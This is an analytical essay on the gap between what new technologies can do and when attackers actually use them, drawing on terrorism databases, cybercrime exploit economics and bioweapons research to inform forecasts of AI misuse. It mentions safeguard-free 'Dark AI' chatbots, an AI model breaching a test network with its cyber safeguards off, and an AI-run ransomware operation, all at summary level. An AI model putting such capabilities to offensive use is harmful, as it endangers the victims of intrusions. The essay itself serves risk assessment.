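# Why malicious use of new technology lags behind capability, and what this means for forecasts of AI misuse

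## What the gap between capability and use is, and how it is measured

Malicious use of a new technology tends to start late and stay narrow. Terrorists still rely mostly on guns and bombs, criminals keep using old tools long after better ones exist, and attackers may not use a method for years after researchers have shown that it works, if they ever do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this gap a practical problem for forecasters, because much of the evidence about AI's gravest dangers comes from tests of what the systems can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases its account of crime and other misuse on many incidents, but its account of catastrophic risk mainly on capability tests and expert opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies translating demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk as the main evidence gap for biological and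 chemical weapons.

Image recognition is a clear example of the gap between capability and use. Researchers showed in a 2013 paper that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, counted more than 18,000 citations of that paper, over 7,700 of them on such "adversarial examples" in image classification. Other teams later demonstrated attacks that might fool self-driving cars or evade malware detectors. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious actor using such calculated changes to do harm in a working product. People who wanted to defeat a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

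The gap is narrower in computer intrusion, and by late 2026 it was closing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, by routes nobody had planted. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A week earlier, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. So real attackers were using AI, but for work well short of what the strongest models could do.

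### Capability, adoption, lag and uplift

Capability means what an attacker could do with a technology if they obtained it and used it competently. The AISI result concerns capability in this sense and does not show whether any criminal could get hold of such a model with its safeguards off. Adoption means repeated use of a technology in real attacks. Forum talk, trials and single incidents, however spectacular, do not count as adoption. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable for an attack and attackers regularly using it.

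Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a tool, compared with the best alternative already available. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three leading models of 2024 on 100 questions that an intruder might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them and got between a third and just over half right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers only sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge. Later models would do better, but the same reasoning applies to them. For weapons, the usual comparison is with an internet search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites controlled studies and new benchmarks which suggest that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, but it calls for larger studies before the point is treated as settled.

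AI can give attackers uplift without giving them new tools. The NCSC has described agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools in sequence with little human direction. The hacking tools gave a typical attacker nothing they lacked before, but the agency still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls gains in the scale and speed of attacks "throughput uplift".

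### From a capability to a recorded attack

Several things have to happen before a capability turns into an entry in somebody's records. Someone must want to do harm. That person must then

1. learn that the tool exists and would serve the purpose;
2. obtain it;
3. be able to operate it;
4. prefer it to the alternatives;
5. try it in an attack;
6. succeed;
7. leave traces that somebody notices and correctly attributes to the tool.

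Laboratory tests provide evidence mostly about steps 3 and 6. For this reason, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (2024) that evaluators should study attackers' readiness to adopt a technology as well as the technology itself.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to do harm and must get past seven obstacles, each of which stops half of those who reach it. About eight people would get past all seven (0.5⁷, or 1 in 128), even though no single obstacle is severe. Removing one obstacle entirely, say by making the tool free to all, would only raise that number to about sixteen. Partly easing all seven would have a much larger effect. If 80% of people got past each one, about 210 would get through.

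The percentages can be multiplied only if each one is a share of the people who passed the earlier steps. Percentages of the whole thousand, for example from one survey of who has heard of a tool and another of who could operate it, can't be multiplied in this way because the steps depend on one another. If half of the thousand pass each step, 500 remain when the same people pass every time, but nobody remains when the half who could operate the tool are the half who already own something better.

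Real attackers show both patterns. A competent programmer is more likely than most people to hear of a new hacking tool, find a copy and get it running, so people who complete one of steps 1 to 3 tend to complete the others. A packaged product makes all three easier. But the people a tool seems most likely to help may have a good substitute. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that low-skilled members of cybercrime forums had little use for AI coding tools when ready-made attack scripts already did the job. Attackers also learn from each other's successes, which is part of why new methods spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

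Unlike the other steps, step 7 does not affect the harm. In the example, sixteen people succeed, but only eight appear in the records. A researcher who sees only those eight cannot tell whether the method is rare or well hidden.

### When the clock starts and stops

An adoption lag can be measured from the first demonstration of a method, from when the technology becomes cheap and easy to get, or from when a packaged product that requires little skill goes on sale. It can end at the first attack or when use becomes common. One technology can therefore have six different lags, and people who disagree about how slow attackers are may just be measuring between different dates.

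The measured lag depends on what counts as capability, as break-ins run entirely by a language model show. Researchers were already publishing work on language models and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in 2023. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) lists an operation called JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented case of ransomware (locking a victim's data for payment) in which a language model did all the work. The lag is therefore about three years if a model counts as capable once it can help with parts of an intrusion, but three months if it must be able to complete one.

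The choice of starting point also changes what the lag measures. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2019), as summarised by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, argues that most violent non-state actors (groups or individuals outside government who use violence for political, religious or criminal ends) adopt a technology only after it has passed thresholds of cost, availability, proof of concept and ease of use. A lag measured from the first demonstration therefore includes the years engineers and manufacturers took to bring the technology to those thresholds. Measuring from the release of a packaged product shows attackers' own hesitation more clearly. That release may be the only sensible starting point for ordinary cybercriminals if *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) is right that AI will reach them through "capability packaging",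 meaning services that generate phishing kits, adapt published exploits and guide buyers once they are inside a network.

The length of the lag for armed drones depends on which end date is used. Militants have used commercial drones to deliver explosives for more than ten years, with the Houthis and Islamic State among the first, so the lag to a first attack ended long ago. If the lag ends only with repeated use, the evidence is more mixed. A study cited by CREST found 18 militant actors worldwide that were each linked to more than five drone attacks between 2013 and 2023. In the United States, the FBI director was still describing several *attempts* to arm drones with homemade bombs in February 2022.

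Some lags have no end date, so only their minimum length is known. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote, adversarial examples had gone about eleven years without a documented malicious success. An average that covers only technologies attackers eventually adopted leaves out such cases and therefore underestimates the typical lag.

### What the records can and cannot show

The best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both of which draw mainly on news reports. They held 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined them in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The paper describes a funnel that incidents pass through before they are recorded: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise the part AI played, a record must survive and reach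 a person who reports it, and the report must reach the database and fit its definitions. Some incidents are lost at each step, and the losses multiply as they do in the longer chain. A shocking reply from an American chatbot gets through easily, but a terrorist plot may not, because governments withhold details for national security reasons.

Raw counts from such databases mix three quantities: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often use leads to harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public attention to AI increases reporting just as usage grows, while incidents that have become routine drop out of the news. One entry can also represent many events. When Mengesha and colleagues ran a trial count on a different subject, chatbots and self-harm, twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. An incident database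 can prove that a kind of attack has happened and can usually provide a minimum count, but it cannot provide a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, explicitly gives no rate because its counts depend on who publishes.

Forums bring researchers closer to the attackers. Hughes and colleagues worked from a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, picked out 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that touched on AI, and analysed 3,203 of them by hand. Such posts can reveal interest, disappointment and prices long before any victim complains. But forum members also boast and advertise. The researchers found many offers of "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards, and very little discussion of whether they worked. The search method can also distort the results. The researchers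 judged that relying only on the threads a language model had selected as relevant to AI-assisted coding and hacking would have given a "wholly misleading" picture of activity. Their study also leaves out states and serious organised crime, whose members have no need to discuss their work on a forum.

AI companies can see what people type into their models, which forum researchers cannot, but they see only their own customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private. One argument published in The Cipher Brief is that serious adversaries will avoid mainstream public models, so observers won't be able to watch them adopt AI. A company also reports more cases when it spends more on detection, and many of those cases are harms it prevented. Security vendors publish threat reports too, but Hughes and colleagues warn that these firms have clear incentives to present small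 experiments as a major phenomenon. Outsiders can rarely check the reports because the firms generally don't share the underlying data.

Government agencies have the widest range of evidence. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, so it can cover state activity that never reaches the press, but readers must take part of the evidence on trust. Official warnings also mix what has happened with what officials expect. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered one such warning on 3 November, when experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated it to September. The two statements concern slightly different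 things, but together they suggest that even a well-placed agency may need a couple of months to notice a change.

AI use that leaves no mark on the finished attack is hard to detect in any of these sources. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) notes that the FBI's complaint figures for earlier years counted voice-cloning fraud under business email compromise, and that many victims never file a complaint. Phishing counts have the same problem. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI saw no notable increase in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and that an industry group recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. They infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck. They may well be right, but the total would also have stayed flat if criminals had replaced their human writers with a model and sent as many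 emails as before. The cases that defenders do detect may also be unrepresentative. The NCSC describes current agentic frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so clumsy users will be over-represented among those caught.

### Four kinds of attacker

Terrorists, lone attackers, profit-seeking criminals and states drop out at different steps of the chain, so a lag measured for one group is a poor predictor of the lag for the others.

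Most terrorist groups adopt technology in the middle or late part of its life, according to CREST, with occasional exceptions. One was Louis Beam of the Ku Klux Klan, who set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists in 1984, when fewer than one American in ten owned a computer. Lone attackers often have the same political or religious motives as these groups, but each has to find, obtain and master the tool without colleagues who have the skills they lack.

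Profit-seeking criminals judge a new tool by its cost and return. Hughes and colleagues treat them as an economy of small technology firms, most of which buy or copy their tools and invent very little. These criminals differ greatly in skill. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that novices often cannot spot the mistakes in a model's output. It also relays an assessment by the security firm CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups stand to gain most, because they can check the output but are short of staff and time. Criminals also leave the fullest record, because they advertise to one another and have many victims.

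States have the money and trained staff to get past steps that stop other attackers. The NCSC judged in 2025, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, while most attackers would use off-the-shelf ones. States also vary, and CrowdStrike places North Korea in the same middle tier as the larger criminal gangs. The most capable states are also the best at hiding what they use, so their adoption of a method may not appear in any public record until a rival government or a security company decides to expose it.

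## Why attackers keep to methods that already work

An attacker who knows about a new tool, can get it and could learn to use it may still prefer the old one. Records of terrorist attacks show such choices over a long period. Terrorist groups plan in secret, but news reports usually identify the weapon, so researchers can count what attackers chose even when they don't know why.

### Guns, bombs and little else

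Jackson and Frelinger of the RAND Corporation began *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (2007) with just over 22,000 attacks between 1980 and 2005. They dropped those in which they could not determine the weapon and drew a random sample of 5,000 from the rest. They then read each description and recoded the weapon, because the source database grouped planted bombs with grenades and rockets. The table gives their counts, leaving out 67 uses of sniping, manual sabotage and miscellaneous weapons. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 185 attacks combined several weapons.

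| Weapon | Incidents | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and planted explosives | 2,336 | 46.7% |
| Firearms | 1,511 | 30.2% |
| Fire and firebombs | 550 | 11.0% |
| Rockets | 227 | 4.5% |
| Mortars | 199 | 4.0% |
| Hand grenades | 168 | 3.4% |
| Knives and other sharp objects | 70 | 1.4% |
| Rocket-propelled grenades | 50 | 1.0% |
| Chemical agents | 16 | 0.3% |
| Biological agents | 2 | 0.04% |

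Chemical and biological agents appeared in 18 attacks, or about one in 280. Attackers also tended to choose the simpler version of a weapon. In reports detailed enough to tell the two apart, thrown firebombs such as Molotov cocktails outnumbered more sophisticated incendiary devices by almost nine to one. Only seven incidents involved sniping, which Jackson and Frelinger describe as the high end of firearms use.

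About 61% of the attacks in the sample date from 2001 to 2005, the end of the period, because the older part of the database covers only international incidents. The sample also includes only attacks, not abandoned weapons projects, so the counts show what groups used but understate how often they were interested in other weapons.

Larger and later counts show much the same pattern. In *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (2021), which covers 168,003 events from 1970 to 2019, explosives accounted for 49% of events, firearms for 27%, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together for 0.2%. The Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC) recorded 58,898 incidents from 2018 to 2024, which HSToday's *Strategic Lethality* breaks down as 44% firearms, 21% explosives and 16% improvised explosive devices. Guns were more common than bombs in that database, but together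 they still made up about four in five attacks. Small differences between the databases mean little, because their categories differ. GTTAC counts rockets, mortars and grenades as explosives, and adding those to Jackson and Frelinger's guns and bombs would raise the combined share in their data from about three-quarters to nearly nine in ten.

The most active terrorist groups still rely mainly on established methods. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (Institute for Economics and Peace, 2026) counted 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025. Armed attacks made up 78% of Islamic State's incidents and 76% of those by JNIM, a coalition of al-Qaeda affiliates in the Sahel. Al-Shabaab, in Somalia, still uses a method that the Index traces back to 2013, in which a suicide car bomb breaches a perimeter and gunmen enter through the gap. Groups often use newer technology to support these older methods. In April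 2025, JNIM used a drone to watch a barracks in Burkina Faso before sending in gunmen, and the attack killed about 54 soldiers.

Attackers in the European Union use even simpler weapons. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) lists 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks and five shootings. Of the 12 lone attackers who completed an attack, nine used a blade. Arson was the most common method in 2024, with 22 attacks, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. The most common method therefore changed within a year, but both arson and stabbing are very old techniques. Europol also reports continuing interest in drones and 3D-printed weapons, and drones featured regularly in propaganda in 2025. Its breakdown of attack methods for that year includes no drone attacks, though it gives no method for four of the 45.

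### Habit or calculation

The usual name for this pattern is operational conservatism, a tendency to prefer familiar, reliable methods to new ones. Hoffman (2014), in *Low-Tech Terrorism*, argued that even the most radical groups prefer the modest but assured effects of weapons they know to the risk of failing with exotic ones. He cited Brian Jenkins, who observed in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative". Hoffman thought the obvious reasons were ease and cost, and the disappointing record of chemical and biological weapons gave groups little cause to reconsider. He acknowledged that weapons have improved. Today's guns fire faster than the revolver that the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich used in 1878, and today's bombs need less explosive. But he argued that innovation mostly adapts an existing tactic, as when al-Qaeda turned hijacked airliners into missiles.

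Conservatism can easily become a circular explanation: attackers use old methods because they prefer old methods. The preference itself may come from habit or from a judgment that the old methods still work best. If attackers act from habit, they will stay with a familiar weapon for some time after a better one becomes available. If they stay because the old weapon still serves them best, they should switch soon after that stops being true. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while conditions hold steady, so decades of attacks with guns and bombs cannot show which is correct.

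Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019), in *Choose Your Weapon*, studied the mix of guns and bombs used by more than 350 groups and found evidence that the choice was calculated. They explained it by a group's goals and size. Firing a gun exposes the attacker to more danger than planting a bomb, so a group with few recruits cannot risk many shootings. Guns are also more precise, and a group that wants to keep order among a population needs them. Small groups should therefore lean towards bombs, and large groups that want to govern should lean towards guns. Both goals and size did affect the choice, although militias and groups whose aims cross national borders were exceptions.

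Some groups look much as this theory would predict. The Communist Combatant Cells, a small Belgian group of the 1980s, used only explosives in the 15 attacks that Jackson and Frelinger examined. JNIM controls territory in Mali and Burkina Faso and relies mostly on guns. The Pakistani Taliban hold no territory, and armed attacks made up only half of their 595 incidents in 2025. These few cases illustrate the theory but don't prove it.

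Koehler-Derrick and Milton's result weakens the idea that terrorists choose weapons merely out of habit. But it doesn't explain why they consider so few weapons, since a group can compare guns and bombs carefully without ever considering a third option.

Attackers keep to familiar weapons partly because a group that stops practising with a weapon loses the ability to use it. A wide arsenal therefore suits organisations with many members and frequent attacks, while others do better to master a few weapons that suit many purposes. Jackson and Frelinger compared the arsenals of fifty groups and found that they used five types of weapon on average. Only five groups used more than seven. Almost all the groups with three or fewer types concentrated on firearms, explosives or both, which were the most versatile weapons in the sample. Attackers combined explosives with 12 other types of weapon and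 firearms with 11, while mortars were good for little except shelling an area or hitting a protected target.

Learning a new method can also give an attacker away, because it may require internet searches that a knife attack would not. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure. Their searches for instructions led to their detection, according to Europol.

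### Two checklists of what attackers want

Two lists try to set out what makes a weapon or tool attractive to attackers in general. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who approach terrorism as they would ordinary crime, by asking what makes it easy to commit, chose nine properties that spell MURDEROUS:

- multi-purpose
- undetectable
- removable, meaning easy to carry
- destructive
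- enjoyable
- reliable
- obtainable
- uncomplicated
- safe for the user

Writing about technologies in general, Audrey Kurth Cronin expects violent non-state actors to favour tools that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable.

Most entries on both lists concern the trouble and risk of using a tool. Only "destructive" on the first list and "effective" on the second describe how much a tool can achieve, which is what demonstrations of new capabilities usually measure.

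Nobody has validated either list. Jackson and Frelinger's findings on versatility fit the entries "multi-purpose" and "multi-use", but fitting existing findings is a much weaker test than prediction. A proper test would score many technologies before anyone knew whether attackers would adopt them, and include those they went on to ignore. The lists also give no weights, and knives show why weights matter. A knife is cheap, easy to conceal, simple to use and very unlikely to malfunction. Blades account for three-quarters of completed lone-actor attacks in Europol's figures for 2025, but only 1.4% of Jackson and Frelinger's sample, in which organised groups are prominent. Such groups presumably wanted to do more damage than a knife allows, and had the people and materials to do it.

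Both lists also score a tool by itself, although its uplift depends on what the attacker already has.

### How a small gain in reliability can change the choice

Suppose that a familiar method works 80% of the time and has an effect of 5 when it works, in arbitrary units. A new method would have an effect of 20 but works only 15% of the time. The expected effects are:

- familiar method: 0.80 × 5 = 4
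- new method: 0.15 × 20 = 3

An attacker who wants the largest expected effect keeps to the familiar method, even though the new one is four times as powerful. At 20% reliability the two are equal, since 0.20 × 20 = 4, and above 20% the new method is better. In general, the attacker switches when

new reliability > old reliability × (old effect ÷ new effect).

An improvement from 10% to 15% would therefore have no visible effect, but a further improvement to 21% would change the attacker's choice. Someone who had seen several improvements make no difference might reasonably but wrongly expect the same of the next one.

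The old method can also get worse. If better security cuts its reliability from 80% to below 60%, its expected effect falls below 3, and the new method becomes the better choice even though it hasn't improved.

Attackers who particularly dislike failure need a higher chance of success before they switch to a new method. Suppose they value an effect at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. The new method must then work 40% of the time before they switch, because 0.4 × √20 equals the existing method's 0.8 × √5. Attackers who enjoy the attention that novelty brings would switch at a lower success rate.

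Learning a new method also takes effort, which weighs most on people who plan to attack once. If mastering the new method takes effort equivalent to 10 units of effect, using it for a single attack is worthwhile only if it works more than 70% of the time (0.70 × 20 − 10 = 4). An attacker who expects to use it ten times can spread that effort across the attacks, so the method needs to work just over 25% of the time. This alone would make lone attackers more conservative than organised groups, which fits the number of knives in Europol's figures.

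Nobody can measure these quantities for real terrorists, who have to guess at the reliability of a weapon they have never used. Attackers also differ, so as a group they would switch to a new method more gradually than any one of them would. The arithmetic fits profit-seeking computer criminals better, because their costs and returns are both in money.

### Why computer criminals reuse old attacks

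Most internet users come through each year apparently unharmed, even though security engineers have traditionally assumed that somebody will exploit any weakness that exists. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks millions of people at once must make a profit on average, and most possible attacks would lose money. The paper gives the example of a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

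As a hypothetical example, if each dog's name cost 50 cents to find, and one in 10,000 opened an account worth $1,000, a criminal who targeted a million people would spend $500,000 and collect $100,000. The same attack might be very profitable against one rich victim whose dog appears all over social media. It would also be profitable against the whole million if software, perhaps a language model, could find the names for less than ten cents each.

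Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concluded that the traditional rule of protecting against every attack makes sense for high-security systems but not for defending two billion internet users from ordinary crime. Ordinary criminals need either attacks whose costs grow slowly as they add targets or an efficient way to find the few victims worth attacking. A method that offers neither may work in a demonstration but never be used in real crimes.

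The same reasoning applies to the timing of attacks. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A reliable one is expensive to write and very cheap to run again, and its supply of victims dries up only slowly, as people install patches. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, worked out how long a mass attacker should wait before adding a new exploit to the old one. In slightly simplified notation, their answer is

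T* = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − K), where K = (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N.

C is the cost of developing the new exploit, and r is the revenue from each compromised machine. N is the number of machines in the target population, and Δθ is the additional share of them that the new exploit could compromise. λ is the rate at which users patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more to develop or would reach fewer new victims. If it would reach no new victims, because it affects the same version of the same software as the old one, the attacker has very little reason to develop it.

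In the formula, the wait drops abruptly to zero once the development cost falls far enough. Suppose that K is 5,000 and that the new exploit costs as much as 10,000 compromised machines bring in. Cutting the development cost by a quarter shortens the wait by only 8%, and cutting it by 49% shortens the wait by 46%, but cutting it by half removes the wait altogether. Allodi and colleagues note that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models, who may exploit any flaw at any time, is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

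They tested the model on records from Symantec, a security company whose products had logged attacks on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. The researchers compared pairs of successive attacks and found that, in every category of software, the second usually used the same flaw as the first. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than a repeat of the old one only after about 800 days. The model also predicts that attackers will hardly ever develop a second exploit for the same version of a program. That held for browser plug-ins and office software, but the results for servers were mixed.

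Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier put the life of an exploit at two years, but they used the same Symantec records, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The records also stop in 2013 and include only attacks that Symantec's products could recognise, which probably makes old exploits look more dominant than they were. The model covers only mass attackers, whereas state agencies and other specialised groups have the resources to write an exploit for a single valuable target.

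Attackers still leave most known flaws alone. CIO Dive reported that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers had exploited less than 1% of them in 2025, even though the firm tracked exploit code for about 10,500 flaws that year. The number of exploits had grown by 16.5%, largely because people were using AI to generate demonstration code, much of which did not work.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equivalent to 1.4% of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the number of published flaws rose, while the number that attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200. The lower percentage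 therefore does not mean that attackers did less.

Attackers have exploited flaws that researchers found with the help of AI about as rarely as other flaws. They had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also covers Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 of those had been published in the standard catalogue of flaws, and attackers had exploited one. Some of these flaws were very recent when VulnCheck counted, so the shares may rise. But mass attackers can already choose from thousands of known flaws, so a longer list is of little use to them in itself.

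Infosecurity Magazine reported that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers therefore seem to be working faster on flaws that were already public. The work-averse model would predict this if exploits were becoming easier to develop, but the figures do not identify the cause.

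### When attackers do change

Some groups never stopped experimenting. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, built its own mortars and kept redesigning them. Jackson and Frelinger describe how its engineers added timers, enlarged the charges as targets became better protected, and fired the weapons horizontally at targets. In the 1970s the group also discovered that the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out, could reliably set off bombs. The RAND data understate this inventiveness because most of the mortar attacks took place inside Northern Ireland and so did not count as international terrorism.

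The Provisional IRA is a good counterexample to the idea that terrorists only imitate. It is weaker evidence against Hoffman's version of conservatism, because nearly all the group's ingenuity went into better ways of delivering and detonating explosives. Learning was also unusually worthwhile for the group, because its campaign lasted decades and its specialists could use each improvement many times.

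Drones are harder to reconcile with the view that attackers are conservative. GTTAC's count of attacks involving drones rose from 209 in 2023 to 503 in 2024, or about 6% of that year's 8,612 incidents. Part of the increase came from groups such as the Houthis and Hezbollah, which often received their drones from Iran, according to HSToday. A state sponsor can supply both a tested weapon and training, which spares a group most of the effort and uncertainty of learning. But jihadists in the Sahel and the National Liberation Army in Colombia also took up drones, and the Sahel groups modified theirs to carry explosives. Conservatism evidently did not prevent drone attacks from increasing rapidly once the weapon worked well enough.

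Attackers also change methods when defenders block the one they were using. Hamas carried out a very large number of rocket and mortar attacks compared with other groups in the RAND data. Jackson and Frelinger attribute this to the security barrier around Israel, which kept out the group's suicide bombers, so it needed weapons that could pass overhead. Across their wider sample, groups used rockets, mortars and rocket-propelled grenades largely against defended targets, and ordinary bombs and hand grenades mostly against undefended ones. The groups seem to have built or bought the more demanding weapon when a simpler one could not reach the target. Jackson and Frelinger caution that they coded targets from news reports, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any exact figure.

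Computer criminals also respond when a method stops working. Allodi and Massacci found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known about a flaw. Allodi and colleagues point out that fraudsters who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards, a crime that requires physical access, quickly update their small set of techniques. Habit alone would not explain why two groups of criminals who both want money differ in how quickly they change techniques.

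When a method is blocked, attackers often switch to another old one. Hamas, for example, turned to rockets and mortars, which were already established weapons, and a mass attacker whose exploit stops working can usually rent or buy a different one on the underground market. Blocking a familiar method speeds up the adoption of a new technology only if that technology is the attackers' next best option and they have the skill to make it work.

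## Skill and organisation as limits on new weapons

The Provisional IRA eventually fired mortars at Downing Street and Heathrow Airport, but its early mortars mainly endangered bystanders and the group itself. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 study of how terrorist groups learn, describes shells that flew far off course and exploded in residential areas and schools. Others failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the members firing them. The group had plans, reportedly from military reference books, and machine shops to build the weapons, but it still had to learn how to make mortars that worked and how to use them.

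The group started with explicit knowledge, which exists in documents, blueprints and devices and passes easily from one person to another. It lacked tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing. A newcomer usually has to learn it from an expert in person or by trial and error, and errors with explosives can be fatal.

### How a group acquires a technology

Jackson's *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001) draws on research into how companies adopt new technology. His framework covers a group's decision to seek a technology and the obstacles to absorbing and using it. It considers factors including the technology itself and the group's age, outside contacts, leadership, structure, money and people. A group has to become aware of a technology, decide to seek it, acquire it, absorb it and use it, and it can fail at any of these stages.

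Groups learn about new methods most easily by watching others use them. But as RAND points out, an observer sees only the effects of an attack and may not learn what it would take to repeat it.

Many groups that know about a weapon never decide to seek it. Rueben Dass, in work excerpted by Small Wars Journal (2026), attributes that decision to a group's strategic goals, leadership, ideology, technical capabilities and outside help. The IRA wanted mortars because the security forces had strengthened their bases and police stations against its usual weapons. The Free Papua Movement did not pursue technologies that would have made it a serious threat, partly because of its goals and ideology. Projects that take several years are also unrealistic for most new groups, since about half of terrorist organisations do not survive their first year, according to a finding cited in an article from the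 Modern War Institute at West Point.

A group can acquire a technology by buying it, building it, hiring someone who has it or getting it from an ally. The IRA could obtain only a few rocket-propelled grenades abroad, so it made its own, with disposable launchers that its members did not have to carry while escaping. RAND (2007) found that groups in the Middle East, Colombia, Indonesia and the United Kingdom had traded destructive technologies even when they had little in common. An instructor from another group can provide both the weapon and the know-how, which helps the recipients avoid many mistakes they would otherwise make.

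Absorption means turning an unfamiliar technology into something the group can rely on, and tacit knowledge matters most here. Early in the IRA's campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. When Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in Southeast Asia, carried out bombings on Christmas Eve 2000, almost half of its 38 devices failed to detonate. Both groups improved by practising and studying their failures, which requires time, a safe place to experiment, and experienced members who stay alive and out of prison.

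Secrecy makes it harder for a group to absorb new technology. A group that spreads what it has learned among many members can survive the loss of an expert, but the police have more chances to intercept a message or recruit an informer. If only a few people hold the knowledge, one arrest can end the programme. Both the IRA and Jemaah Islamiyah relied on a small number of master bombmakers.

Even a group that has absorbed a technology has to use it reliably in real attacks, often through members who did not develop it. Reliable use is easier with simple tools, which a group can hand out widely. RAND chose five groups for their reputation for innovation, so a typical group would probably get stuck earlier and more often than these five did.

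### Tacit knowledge and biological weapons

The best-known argument for tacit knowledge as a barrier comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make to a false analogy with nuclear weapons. Governments can slow a nuclear programme by controlling the scarce materials and specialised technology it needs. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are commercially available, so officials concluded that little stood in the way of a biological weapon.

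She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes, and she concluded that the main barrier was knowledge. Expertise in civilian biology did not carry over directly to weapons. When the Soviet Union set up the Vector facility in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from the local university. They needed about five years to learn the new work, even though scientists from another weapons facility trained them. The American programme had no earlier experience to draw on, and its veterans told her they took about two decades to feel they knew enough. Expertise with one organism also helped little with another, so a programme that switched organisms after a failure had to start again.

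Her interviews also suggest that experts underestimate how much they know. A Russian scientist first told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked him to describe the whole process, he kept adding things the group would have to know, including more kinds of expertise than one person could have. He eventually admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

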